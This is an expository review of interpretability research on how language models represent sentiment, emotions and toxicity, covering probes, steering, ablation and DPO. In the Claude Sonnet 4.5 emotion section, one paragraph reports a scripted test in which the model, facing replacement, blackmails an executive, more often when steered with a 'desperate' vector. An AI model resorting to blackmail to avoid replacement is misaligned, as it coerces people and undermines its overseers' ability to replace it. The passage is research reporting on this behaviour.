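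## Is sentiment a single direction, and does the model use it?

In several language models, one direction in the residual stream tracks whether text is positive or negative. Pythia-2.8B becomes much worse at judging reviews when researchers remove this direction, which is stronger evidence that the model uses it than exists for topic, where most studies report only probe scores. The claim that sentiment is a single direction is harder to justify, because other directions also affect how models judge sentiment, and a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, distinguishes between negative emotions such as sadness and desperation.

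### The sentiment neuron

The idea that a language model might store sentiment in one place is older than GPT-style models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte (roughly the next character). The network was a type of LSTM, which reads text in order and updates a fixed-size state, here 4,096 numbers. It has no attention, so this state must hold anything it retains from earlier in a review.

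"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (Radford et al., 2017) trained a linear probe on an LSTM's state at the end of each text. On SST, the probe classified 91.8 percent of sentences correctly as positive or negative, while the best earlier result was 90.2 percent. One unit stood out in the probe's weights. A threshold on that unit alone was 92.30 percent accurate on IMDB, compared with 92.88 percent for a probe on all 4,096 units. The paper concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained. Later papers call it the sentiment neuron, although it is part of the LSTM's state and not of a feed-forward layer.

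Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were mostly positive when the value was 1 and mostly negative when it was −1, which is evidence that the unit affects the network's output. Some negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, disputed the claim that one unit held almost all the sentiment information. They retrained the probe without that unit among its inputs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

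| Inputs to the probe | SST | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

The neuron nearly matches the full state on IMDB but is about three points behind on the three collections of shorter texts. Removing the neuron lowers accuracy by less than one point, so the other units contain nearly the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most beat the sentiment neuron on SST. The comparison favors the probes because each uses 100 units instead of one, but the result still shows that information about sentiment is spread through the state.

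These experiments changed the probe but not the LSTM, so they can't show whether the LSTM depends on the neuron to predict text.

It is also doubtful that the final state represents the sentiment of a whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of a probe on the full final state fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, about what it would get by calling every sentence positive. A probe on the average state scored 88.03 percent without the extra word and 89.13 percent with it. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten had a similar effect to adding one on SST. The test used all the units, so it doesn't measure how sensitive the sentiment neuron is by itself. However, Radford and colleagues described that neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment and suspected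 that the network focused on the last few sentences of a document.

They also suggest why one unit might carry so much information about sentiment. An LSTM's update acts on each unit separately, which may encourage concepts to be represented by single units. A transformer's residual stream has no comparable operation, so later researchers looked for a direction instead.

### A direction from a few dozen adjectives

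Tigges and colleagues used short artificial reviews in which the adjective and verb are either both positive or both negative, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and fitted a direction to these activations in three main ways.

K-means divides the activations into two groups without using labels, so that each activation is as close as possible to its group's mean. The direction runs from one mean to the other. If the adjectives differ most in whether they praise or condemn, the groups will be the positive and negative adjectives.

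Logistic regression is the ordinary linear probe, with its weight vector w divided by its length.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the direction that has the most effect on the model's output. Let a_p be the activation from a positive prompt, a_n the activation from a negative one, and θ a candidate direction. DAS replaces a_p with

a_p − (a_p·θ)θ + (a_n·θ)θ.

Directional patching replaces the component of a positive prompt's activation along a direction θ with the component from a negative prompt, and leaves everything at right angles to θ unchanged. The model then completes the prompt. Gradient descent adjusts θ so that the swap shifts the model's predictions as far as possible from words like "great" to words like "terrible", or from "terrible" to "great" when the original prompt is negative.

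The table shows the cosine similarity between the directions in each model's first layer. A random direction never had a similarity above 0.05 with any of them.

| Model | K-means and logistic regression | K-means and DAS | Logistic regression and DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| StableLM-3B | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
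| Gemma-2B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Tigges and colleagues interpret the directions as noisy estimates of a single one, which fits Pythia-2.8B well. In StableLM-3B, a cosine similarity of 0.30 puts the two directions about 73 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions, but the two could still behave differently. Some disagreement is likely even if there is only one underlying direction, because k-means finds the offset between cluster centers, while logistic regression finds a direction that predicts the label.

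The directions also apply to ordinary web text, not just the artificial reviews. The researchers projected tokens from web pages onto the first-layer directions in GPT-2 Small and had GPT-4 label the tokens. For the 0.1 percent of tokens with the most extreme projections at either end, classifications from the logistic-regression direction matched GPT-4's labels about 90 percent of the time. Most tokens between the extremes were neutral. These results cover only the sentiment of individual words.

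### Negation

Context changes a word's projection in later layers. In the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you.", "fail" and "doubt" have negative projections after the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and "like" has a positive one. Several layers later, all three projections have changed sign. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples of this kind and compared the first layer with the tenth. The negated word's projection changed sign in 96 percent of them with the k-means and DAS directions, and in all of them with the logistic-regression direction.

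The sentences are few and simple, but fixed scores for each word couldn't produce the change, so the direction reflects more than vocabulary. Among neurons whose outputs point along the sentiment direction, one fires on "hesitate" after a negation and another on "but" after "not bad".

### Patching the direction in real reviews

To test whether a model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 460 pairs of SST phrases, each with one positive and one negative phrase of the same number of tokens. They asked the model for the sentiment of one phrase while replacing its activation's component along the direction, in a single layer, with the component from the other phrase. The directions still came from the artificial reviews.

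| Direction | Artificial reviews: answers flipped (percent) | SST: answers flipped (percent) | SST: average shift in preference (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 | 30.8 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The last column uses logits, the scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The model's preference is the logit for "Positive" minus the logit for "Negative". A shift of 100 percent reverses the preference exactly, for example from 2 to −2, so the answer changes once the shift passes 50 percent. The average DAS shift would reduce a preference of 2 to 0.12, almost enough to change the answer, while the average logistic-regression shift would reduce it to 0.77. The logistic-regression direction therefore shifted the preference about two-thirds as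 far as the DAS direction on average, although it flipped less than a third as many answers.

Even so, the gap shows that the best direction for reading sentiment need not be the best one for changing the model's answer. Logistic regression gives weight to whatever separates the adjectives, including features that later layers may not use. DAS optimises the effect on the output, which is what the patching test measures. In an earlier version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), patching along the difference between the positive and negative means flipped 17.4 percent of the SST answers. This is about the same as logistic regression, so the gap probably isn't due to w being the wrong kind of vector for patching.

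The DAS result may be too high. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and produce activations that the model would never compute from real text. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for all text, but any other value would change the answer. If we patch along the direction (0.71, 0.71), replacing the component of a negative activation, (−1, 0), with that of a positive one, (1, 0), we get (0, 1). This changes the answer, even though the model doesn't use the sentiment information in the first coordinate.

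The DAS direction works on SST, which makes simple overfitting to the artificial reviews less likely but doesn't rule it out. The reported scores are also the best across layers, which will have raised all of them somewhat. The strongest effects on SST were in the middle layers, so the direction isn't just carried over from the token embeddings.

### Removing the direction

In Pythia-2.8B, Tigges and colleagues replaced the projection onto the DAS direction with its average value at every token and layer. Accuracy on SST fell from 100 to 62 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On IMDB, a similar ablation lowered accuracy from 100 to 57 percent.

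Accuracy starts at 100 percent because the researchers kept only reviews that the model had classified correctly. For IMDB, they used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. The results therefore measure how many correct answers stay correct after the ablation, and they are not comparable with a probe's accuracy on a full test set. Accuracy also cannot rise, since there are no wrong answers for the ablation to correct.

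The comparison with random directions only partly addresses this problem. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually accounts for a tiny share of the variation in the activations, so removing it barely disturbs the model. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much of the variation as the sentiment direction does.

Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy on SST and 86 percent on IMDB. This is strong evidence that the model depends on the direction. But the ablation also removed the sentiment of individual words, so it doesn't show that the model stores the sentiment of the review as a whole.

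### Sentiment stored at punctuation

A model can store the sentiment of earlier words at a comma, which has no sentiment of its own. Tigges and colleagues repeated the SST ablation only at commas, using reviews with at least one comma. Accuracy fell from 100 to 82 percent, nearly half the drop from removing the direction everywhere.

They then replaced the entire residual stream at each comma with the average for commas, and accuracy fell to 81 percent. Removing everything that distinguishes one comma from another therefore lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing the sentiment direction alone. This is some of the best evidence that one direction matters, and replacing the whole residual stream doesn't depend on DAS having found the right direction.

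They studied the same effect in stories about two people. For example, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model has to predict whether Jack feels "excited" or "nervous". Attention reads a value vector from each position. The researchers held the attention weights fixed and replaced some of the value vectors with those from a story with the preferences reversed. They did this for the phrases, such as "Jack loves parties", for the punctuation, and for everything together. The table shows the percentage drop in the model's preference for the correct word. A drop of more than 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong word.

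| Model | Phrases only | Punctuation only | All value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 38 | 37 | 75 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46 | 68 | 152 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 100 | 155 |
| Gemma-2B | 68 | 42 | 152 |
| Gemma-7B | 42 | 52 | 120 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 71 | 72 | 181 |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | 36 | 145 |

Punctuation matters in all seven models, and it matters more than the phrases in five. In Pythia-2.8B, the effects of punctuation and the phrases add up to the total effect, so half of it can reasonably be said to pass through punctuation. In Qwen-7B, the two add up to 68 percent, less than half of the 145 percent total, so the effect can't be divided this way.

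Punctuation also becomes more important with distance. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about things like hats and bicycles into a version of the story where each preference ended in a full stop. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This could matter a great deal for long documents, but the test used one story template and distances much shorter than a typical film review.

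A probe for a passage's sentiment may therefore work well at a full stop or comma, even though a person would see no sentiment in the punctuation itself. It might also detect only the sentiment of the latest clause rather than the whole passage.

### Is one direction enough?

The residual accuracy of 62 percent on SST suggests that Pythia-2.8B has other ways to classify a review. Tigges and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 Small, where they traced the answers on artificial reviews to a circuit of nine attention heads. When they patched this circuit at the adjective and verb, changing only the sentiment direction flipped 58 percent of the answers, while changing all directions flipped 97 percent.

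They also used DAS to search for two or three directions at once. On SST, two directions flipped 49.0 percent of answers and three flipped 39.4 percent, both fewer than one direction did. They take this kind of result as evidence for a one-dimensional feature, but the evidence is weak. The training examples contained only clear praise and clear criticism, so extra dimensions had no other distinction to capture and made overfitting easier. They also suspect that the direction could split into more specific kinds of sentiment.

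A single sentiment score can't always distinguish a mixed review from a text that expresses no opinion. In "The cast is superb, but the film is dull", suppose that "superb" scores 1 and "dull" scores −1. Their average is 0, the same as for a neutral plot summary. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for words with strong sentiment, whether positive or negative, which might separate these cases. If strength is the first coordinate and sentiment the second, "superb" might be at (1, 1), "dull" at (1, −1) and a neutral word such as "table" at (0, 0). The two words from the mixed review would then average (1, 0), while the plot summary would stay near (0, 0).

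For the same reason, whether sentiment has one direction or two is partly a matter of convention. If x is the direction for strength and y is the direction for sentiment, then x + y is a direction for positive words and x − y is a direction for negative words, and both pairs of directions span the same plane.

The SST and IMDB tests used only positive and negative labels, so they don't show how the models represent mixed opinions or aspect-level sentiment, such as praise for a restaurant's food and criticism of its service. The stories about Carl and Jack come closest, since the model has to keep two opposite attitudes apart. It can do this with one direction by storing different values at different tokens. A probe that averages the tokens would mix the two attitudes.

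Sentiment intensity is also harder to predict than whether a text is positive or negative. The LSTM of Radford and colleagues set a record on SST's two-way task, but on the five-point scale from very negative to very positive it scored 52.9 percent, slightly below the best result at the time.

### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Recent work on a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked at emotions, which include distinctions that positive and negative sentiment leave out. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for the emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed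 the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. This gave one vector per emotion, which they studied mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The 171 emotion vectors varied most along a direction that corresponded roughly to pleasantness, or valence. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study. But it accounted for only 26 percent of the variation among the vectors, which would lie close to a single line if emotions differed only in pleasantness. The next direction accounted for 15 percent and corresponded to arousal, the difference between calm and agitated emotions, with a correlation of 0.66. More than half of the variation lay along other directions.

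These percentages depend on which words are in the list. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the structure surprising, and expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show something similar. They cite a study by Wu and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders on language models and also found valence and arousal.

One of their tests separates emotion from wording by using two messages that differ only in a dose. In both, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The projection onto the "terrified" vector did not clearly differ in early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the dangerous dose, especially just before the model's reply. An ordinary sentiment label would be positive for both messages, so this vector reflects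 something other than the sentiment the writer expresses.

Negation had a slightly different effect than in GPT-2 Small. When a user wrote that they were not feeling an emotion, that emotion's projection was high at the emotion word in early layers but dropped to nearly zero in later ones. On a two-ended sentiment direction, "not good" can move towards "bad", but the absence of one emotion among 171 doesn't identify another.

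Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, these changes to one activity's score would move its chance of being chosen from 50 percent to about 77 and 15 percent, respectively. Across 35 vectors, those whose projections best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most when added (the correlation was 0.85). The added vectors were large, though, at half the length of a typical activation. Such experiments show that a vector can influence the output, but ablation is better evidence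 that the model normally depends on it.

The clearest evidence that valence alone doesn't explain the vectors' effects on behavior comes from a scripted test of an earlier version of the model. The model plays an AI system that is about to be replaced by a newer one and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In one version of the scenario, it used blackmail 22 percent of the time without any intervention. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. Across the wider set of scenarios, adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so "sad" had an effect in the same direction as "happy" even though its valence is negative, like that of "desperate".

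### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model separates different people's emotions in a conversation partly by token position and partly by direction. They used 16 short texts in which two people felt different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, for example as "her", the projection onto that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones. This suggests that the model retrieves the emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant.

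They also generated dialogues, choosing each speaker's emotion independently. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotion. Sadness therefore has at least two directions in this model, one for the current speaker and one for the other speaker. The pattern was the same for a user talking to an AI assistant and for two characters with generic names. A sentiment probe trained on reviews, where the writer is the only speaker, might miss the other speaker's feelings in a conversation.

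As in the smaller models, punctuation was informative. The researchers measured projections onto the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of a user's message and at the colon that introduces the assistant's reply. Projections at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average projections during the reply, compared with 0.59 for the full stop. The colon seems to reflect the emotional tone of the upcoming reply more than that of the user's message.

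Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a signal that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a logistic-regression probe to choose among 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues its accuracy was between 39 and 83 percent, depending on the type of scenario, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of natural documents, the passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, which the held-out dialogues would have shared.

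## What does a toxicity probe detect?

A toxicity probe detects whatever separates the comments that raters called toxic from the rest. In the standard datasets, much of that difference is offensive words, and the probes' directions tend to point towards swear words. The probes also detect more than vocabulary, but it is unclear how much of this is hostility and how much is the writer's dialect or the group a comment mentions. Subtracting the probe's direction makes a model's text less toxic, though perhaps mainly by making swear words less likely.

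### What counts as toxic

Civil Comments counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that might discourage people from joining the conversation. IsHate, another collection of online comments, labels only hate speech, meaning attacks, stereotypes and derogatory content aimed at protected groups. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) treats these definitions as similar enough to merge, but a comment can meet one and not the other. One of the paper's examples, "Stop confusing liberals with facts", is arguably toxic by the Civil Comments definition, but it isn't hate speech unless liberals are a protected group.

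The definition also affects what counts as an error. HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors, labels abuse of an individual as not hateful if it doesn't target a protected group. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 wrongly called 62 percent of these abuse cases hateful. A toxicity dataset would probably count the same answers as correct.

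Raters disagree too, partly because of their own beliefs. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, in which raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked members of targeted groups about slurs that their communities have partly reclaimed, and found that members of the same group can disagree. It asked separately whether a slur was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report it, and a single toxic-or-not label can't record both answers.

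Sometimes the labels come from another classifier rather than from people. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained probes on a language model's own replies and labelled a reply toxic if a separate classifier scored it at least 0.5. Such a probe learns to predict the classifier's output, including its mistakes.

### Offensive words

We can interpret a probe on the final layer by taking the dot product of its weight vector w with the output vector of every vocabulary item. The tokens with the highest products are those that adding w to the residual stream would make more likely. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, did this for probes trained on Jigsaw comments in four models. (DPO is a training method explained later in this section.) In GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the top tokens were mostly swear words and insults. In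 Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the top tokens were.

The probes may still detect more than those words, because a few top tokens give a very incomplete description of a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Lee and Kondor's comparison, a toxicity probe clearly outperformed word counts even when the toxic and harmless texts used similar vocabulary.

Tests of related probes, trained to detect harmful requests, give reason for caution. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts written to defeat keyword matching. But much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and typical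 instruction phrasing. In one setting, their accuracy fell from at least 99 percent on four benchmarks to between 18 and 37 percent on cleaned versions meant to control for these patterns.

### Identity groups and dialect

If abusive comments in the training data often mention Muslims, a classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) cites several studies in which ordinary toxicity classifiers made this mistake, particularly for groups often targeted online.

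A toxicity probe could detect which group a text mentions rather than whether the text is toxic, because activations also contain information about the group. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained linear probes for race and ethnicity on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minorities. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top tokens for the "Asian" direction included "Asian" and "Chinese", so that probe may have detected little more than the group's name. The top tokens for the "Black" direction were mostly unrelated fragments of words and code.

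According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), 421 HateCheck templates appear in identical form for seven groups, with the same label each time. If a probe's score changes when "women" replaces "immigrants" in the same sentence, the probe is responding to the group named.

Dialect can mislead a classifier in the same way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Telling raters the likely dialect of a tweet made them less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from the labels.

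*How AI Fails* (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave an average toxicity score of 0.279 to texts in African American English and 0.148 to texts in Standard American English. Some of this gap could reflect differences in topic, unless the two sets of texts match in content. Paired texts isolate dialect better, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used pairs of inputs in the two dialects to compute a dialect direction at each layer of a language model. A toxicity probe trained on biased labels could give weight to such a direction, but none of these studies measured whether one does.

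### Quoted insults and hostility without slurs

"You people are vermin" is an attack, while "Calling people vermin is disgusting" condemns one. A detector of offensive words would treat them alike. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested for this error with hateful statements and replies that repeated some of their wording to refute them. The toxicity score of Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, wrongly flagged 20 percent of the replies and missed 37 percent of the hateful statements. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 percent and missed 20 percent.

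HateCheck's version of the test is harder. It includes cases that quote hate speech to condemn it, and in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama-3 labeled 94 percent of them hateful. Two other models made the same mistake in 77 and 85 percent of them. Llama-3 was wrong on only 6 percent of the cases with harmless profanity, so it wasn't flagging every swear word.

All of these were trained classifiers or prompted models, so a probe might do better or worse. Even a good score would need a baseline. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) collected texts in a mixture of Hindi and English that either used a slur or condemned its use, then masked the slurs. The best word-based model still classified both texts correctly in 82 percent of the pairs, using cues such as the Hindi for "don't say" and "wrong". A probe could pass a test with quoted insults by detecting the same cues.

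A probe might also make the opposite error and miss hostile text that contains no slurs. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trained linear probes on frozen vectors from NV-Embed, a language model adapted to produce text embeddings. The probes scored about three points of F1 higher than a fine-tuned version of E5, a smaller embedding model, on ToxiGen, but the fine-tuned model did better on two other datasets of implicit hate. A linear probe can therefore detect some hostility that isn't explicit. A probe on an ordinary language model may do less well, because NV-Embed was trained to summarise whole texts in its vectors.

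### Toxicity in other languages

A probe that only detects English swear words should fail on Russian text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined a similar question using SAE latents from two Qwen3 models and texts in 13 languages. For each latent, it calculated the share of toxic texts in which the latent fired at least once and subtracted the corresponding share of harmless texts. It selected the latents with the largest differences and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired on any token. In English, ten or fewer latents were enough for an F1 above 0.90 at the best layer, compared with 0.67 for classifying every text as toxic.

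The latents selected for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. Latents selected on English texts worked well for Russian and French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model.

This rules out a detector that only recognises English spellings. But the shared latents could represent swearing in several languages rather than hostility, and poor transfer to Amharic could mean that the models know little Amharic. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also found that training on the target language worked best and that transfer from English moderately lowered F1. Its five languages came from the same collection as *Qwen-Scope*'s, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

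### Bypassing toxic neurons in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a toxicity probe to study how training makes a model less toxic. They averaged GPT-2 Medium's last-layer activations over each of 561,808 Jigsaw comments and trained a linear probe on 90 percent of the averages. The probe was 94 percent accurate on the rest.

The paper doesn't report what share of the comments was harmless, so the probe's 94 percent accuracy is hard to judge. If 90 percent were harmless, the probe would make only 40 percent fewer errors than labeling every comment harmless. If 94 percent were harmless, it would be no more accurate than that.

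They then looked for neurons that write toxicity into the residual stream. The output of a feed-forward layer is, apart from a constant,

MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n,

where m_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. The researchers took the 128 vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Several promoted swear words, and one promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

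Next, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to write the preferred one and less likely to write the other. They used 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and generated the toxic ones by using the probe to steer the model. The training therefore targeted roughly the kind of toxicity that the probe detects.

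On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the vectors aligned with the probe hardly changed. Their neurons were less active because small changes throughout earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors rather than removing them. They also restored the original toxicity with a small change to the trained model, which is good evidence that the model had kept the ability to produce toxic text.

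But changes in those neurons' activations explain only a small part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues set the activations of the 256 most probe-aligned neurons in each original model to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17 percent in Mistral-7B, 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

The rest came from small changes across many neurons. Some that push towards the probe's direction became less active, and some that push away from it became more active. Changing all the neurons that had moved the model away from toxicity reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. This is partly expected, because the researchers left out the neurons that had moved the model towards it, almost half of the total.

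### Changing what the model writes

Lee and colleagues also made GPT-2 less toxic without further training, by subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction from its last-layer activations while it wrote. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.6, a small loss of fluency.

The loss was much larger in newer models. Yang and colleagues compared subtraction with DPO and a third method. The third method edits neuron activations according to whether each neuron's vector points towards or away from the probe's direction. Each cell below gives the toxicity score, then the factor by which perplexity changed.

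| Model | Original toxicity | Probe direction subtracted | DPO | Neurons edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 (×1.12) | 0.210 (×1.07) | 0.203 (×1.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 (×2.18) | 0.241 (×2.12) | 0.241 (×1.02) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 (×2.48) | 0.245 (×1.72) | 0.216 (×0.95) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 (×1.60) | 0.191 (×1.28) | 0.125 (×1.01) |

Editing the neurons looks much better than subtraction, but it degrades the models in a way that perplexity doesn't measure. The overlap between the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations fell by 5 to 13 percent.

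Subtracting the probe's direction may work much like a penalty on a list of words. This explanation of the subtraction results is simpler than the idea that the models use the direction to represent toxicity. The model computes each token's score from the last-layer activation, so subtracting the same vector at every position lowers the scores of the tokens it points towards, mostly swear words, by a roughly fixed amount. This would happen whether or not the model represents hostility along that direction.

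The way researchers measure toxicity can hide the difference between contempt and swearing. Yang and colleagues scored the outputs with Detoxify, a classifier that *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes as trained mostly on explicit language. A model that expressed the same contempt without swearing could be rated much less toxic.

Other attempts to find one direction for toxicity have been less successful. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) found that amplifying individual toxic vectors made outputs more toxic but suppressing them had little effect, and argues that toxicity occupies a subspace of several directions. *DAPI* (2025) trained a separate probe for each category of toxicity and subtracted whichever directions applied. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found no valid direction using ToxiGen. Ablating one candidate made the output unintelligible, and with the other, the model no longer refused outright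 but still didn't write toxic text.

### Tracing the features behind a probe's score

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, asked which computations in a model produce a probe's score. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and replaced the feed-forward layers with a transcoder, a network that approximates these layers' outputs using sparse learned features. Holding attention and other nonlinear parts fixed, they could then trace which features contributed most to the score of the next token, as earlier work mostly did, and also to the score of a probe.

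The four probes were for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The toxicity training texts came from ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites of the same content. The sentiment texts were film reviews. The two classes for reasoning were questions that require several facts and questions that require one, and for truthfulness they were true and false statements. Each probe's direction was the difference between the two classes' average activations at the last token.

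For each of 50 prompts per concept, they traced the features behind the probe's score and those behind the next token. They then ablated the features found only for the probe, only for the token, or for both. The last three columns each give the new probe score, followed by the percentage of prompts for which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept and model | Probe accuracy (percent) | Original score | Probe-only features ablated | Token-only features ablated | Shared features ablated |
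|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma | 90.0 | 102.5 | 41.3 (0) | 101.8 (100) | 36.5 (38) |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 80.1 | 28.3 | −12.1 (0) | 28.7 (100) | 0.6 (30) |
| Reasoning, Gemma | 87.6 | −21.4 | −16.4 (0) | −20.9 (92) | −11.2 (17) |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 88.2 | 41.9 | 29.8 (25) | 41.8 (100) | 2.9 (67) |
| Toxicity, Llama | 90.9 | 0.43 | −0.10 (0) | 0.43 (100) | 0.67 (78) |
| Sentiment, Llama | 63.0 | −0.47 | 2.40 (0) | −0.48 (100) | 0.45 (25) |
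| Reasoning, Llama | 76.5 | 0.60 | 0.39 (0) | 0.57 (100) | −0.33 (58) |
| Truthfulness, Llama | 55.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 (0) | 0.09 (100) | 0.08 (17) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating text depend on separate mechanisms. In Gemma, ablating the probe-only features for toxicity cut the toxicity score by 60 percent without changing any next tokens. Ablating the token-only features changed every next token but barely changed the score.

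Much of this separation comes from how the features were chosen. A probe-only feature is one that contributes strongly to the probe's score but not to the next token's score. If the tracing is accurate, ablating such features should change the probe's score and leave the next token's score unchanged. The same pattern would probably appear for any two scores that depend on partly different features, including the score of a random direction. Tracing is only an approximation, so the experiment could have failed, and its success is good evidence that the tracing works. It is much weaker evidence that the model has one mechanism for recognising toxicity and another for writing.

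The shared features are more informative, and they support the opposite conclusion. In Gemma, about 166 of the roughly 356 features behind the toxicity score also contributed to the next token. Ablating these shared features lowered the score slightly more than ablating the 190 or so probe-only features, and it changed 38 percent of the next tokens. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for nearly all of the score. The experiment didn't ablate equal numbers of random features as a control, so we can't tell how much of each effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

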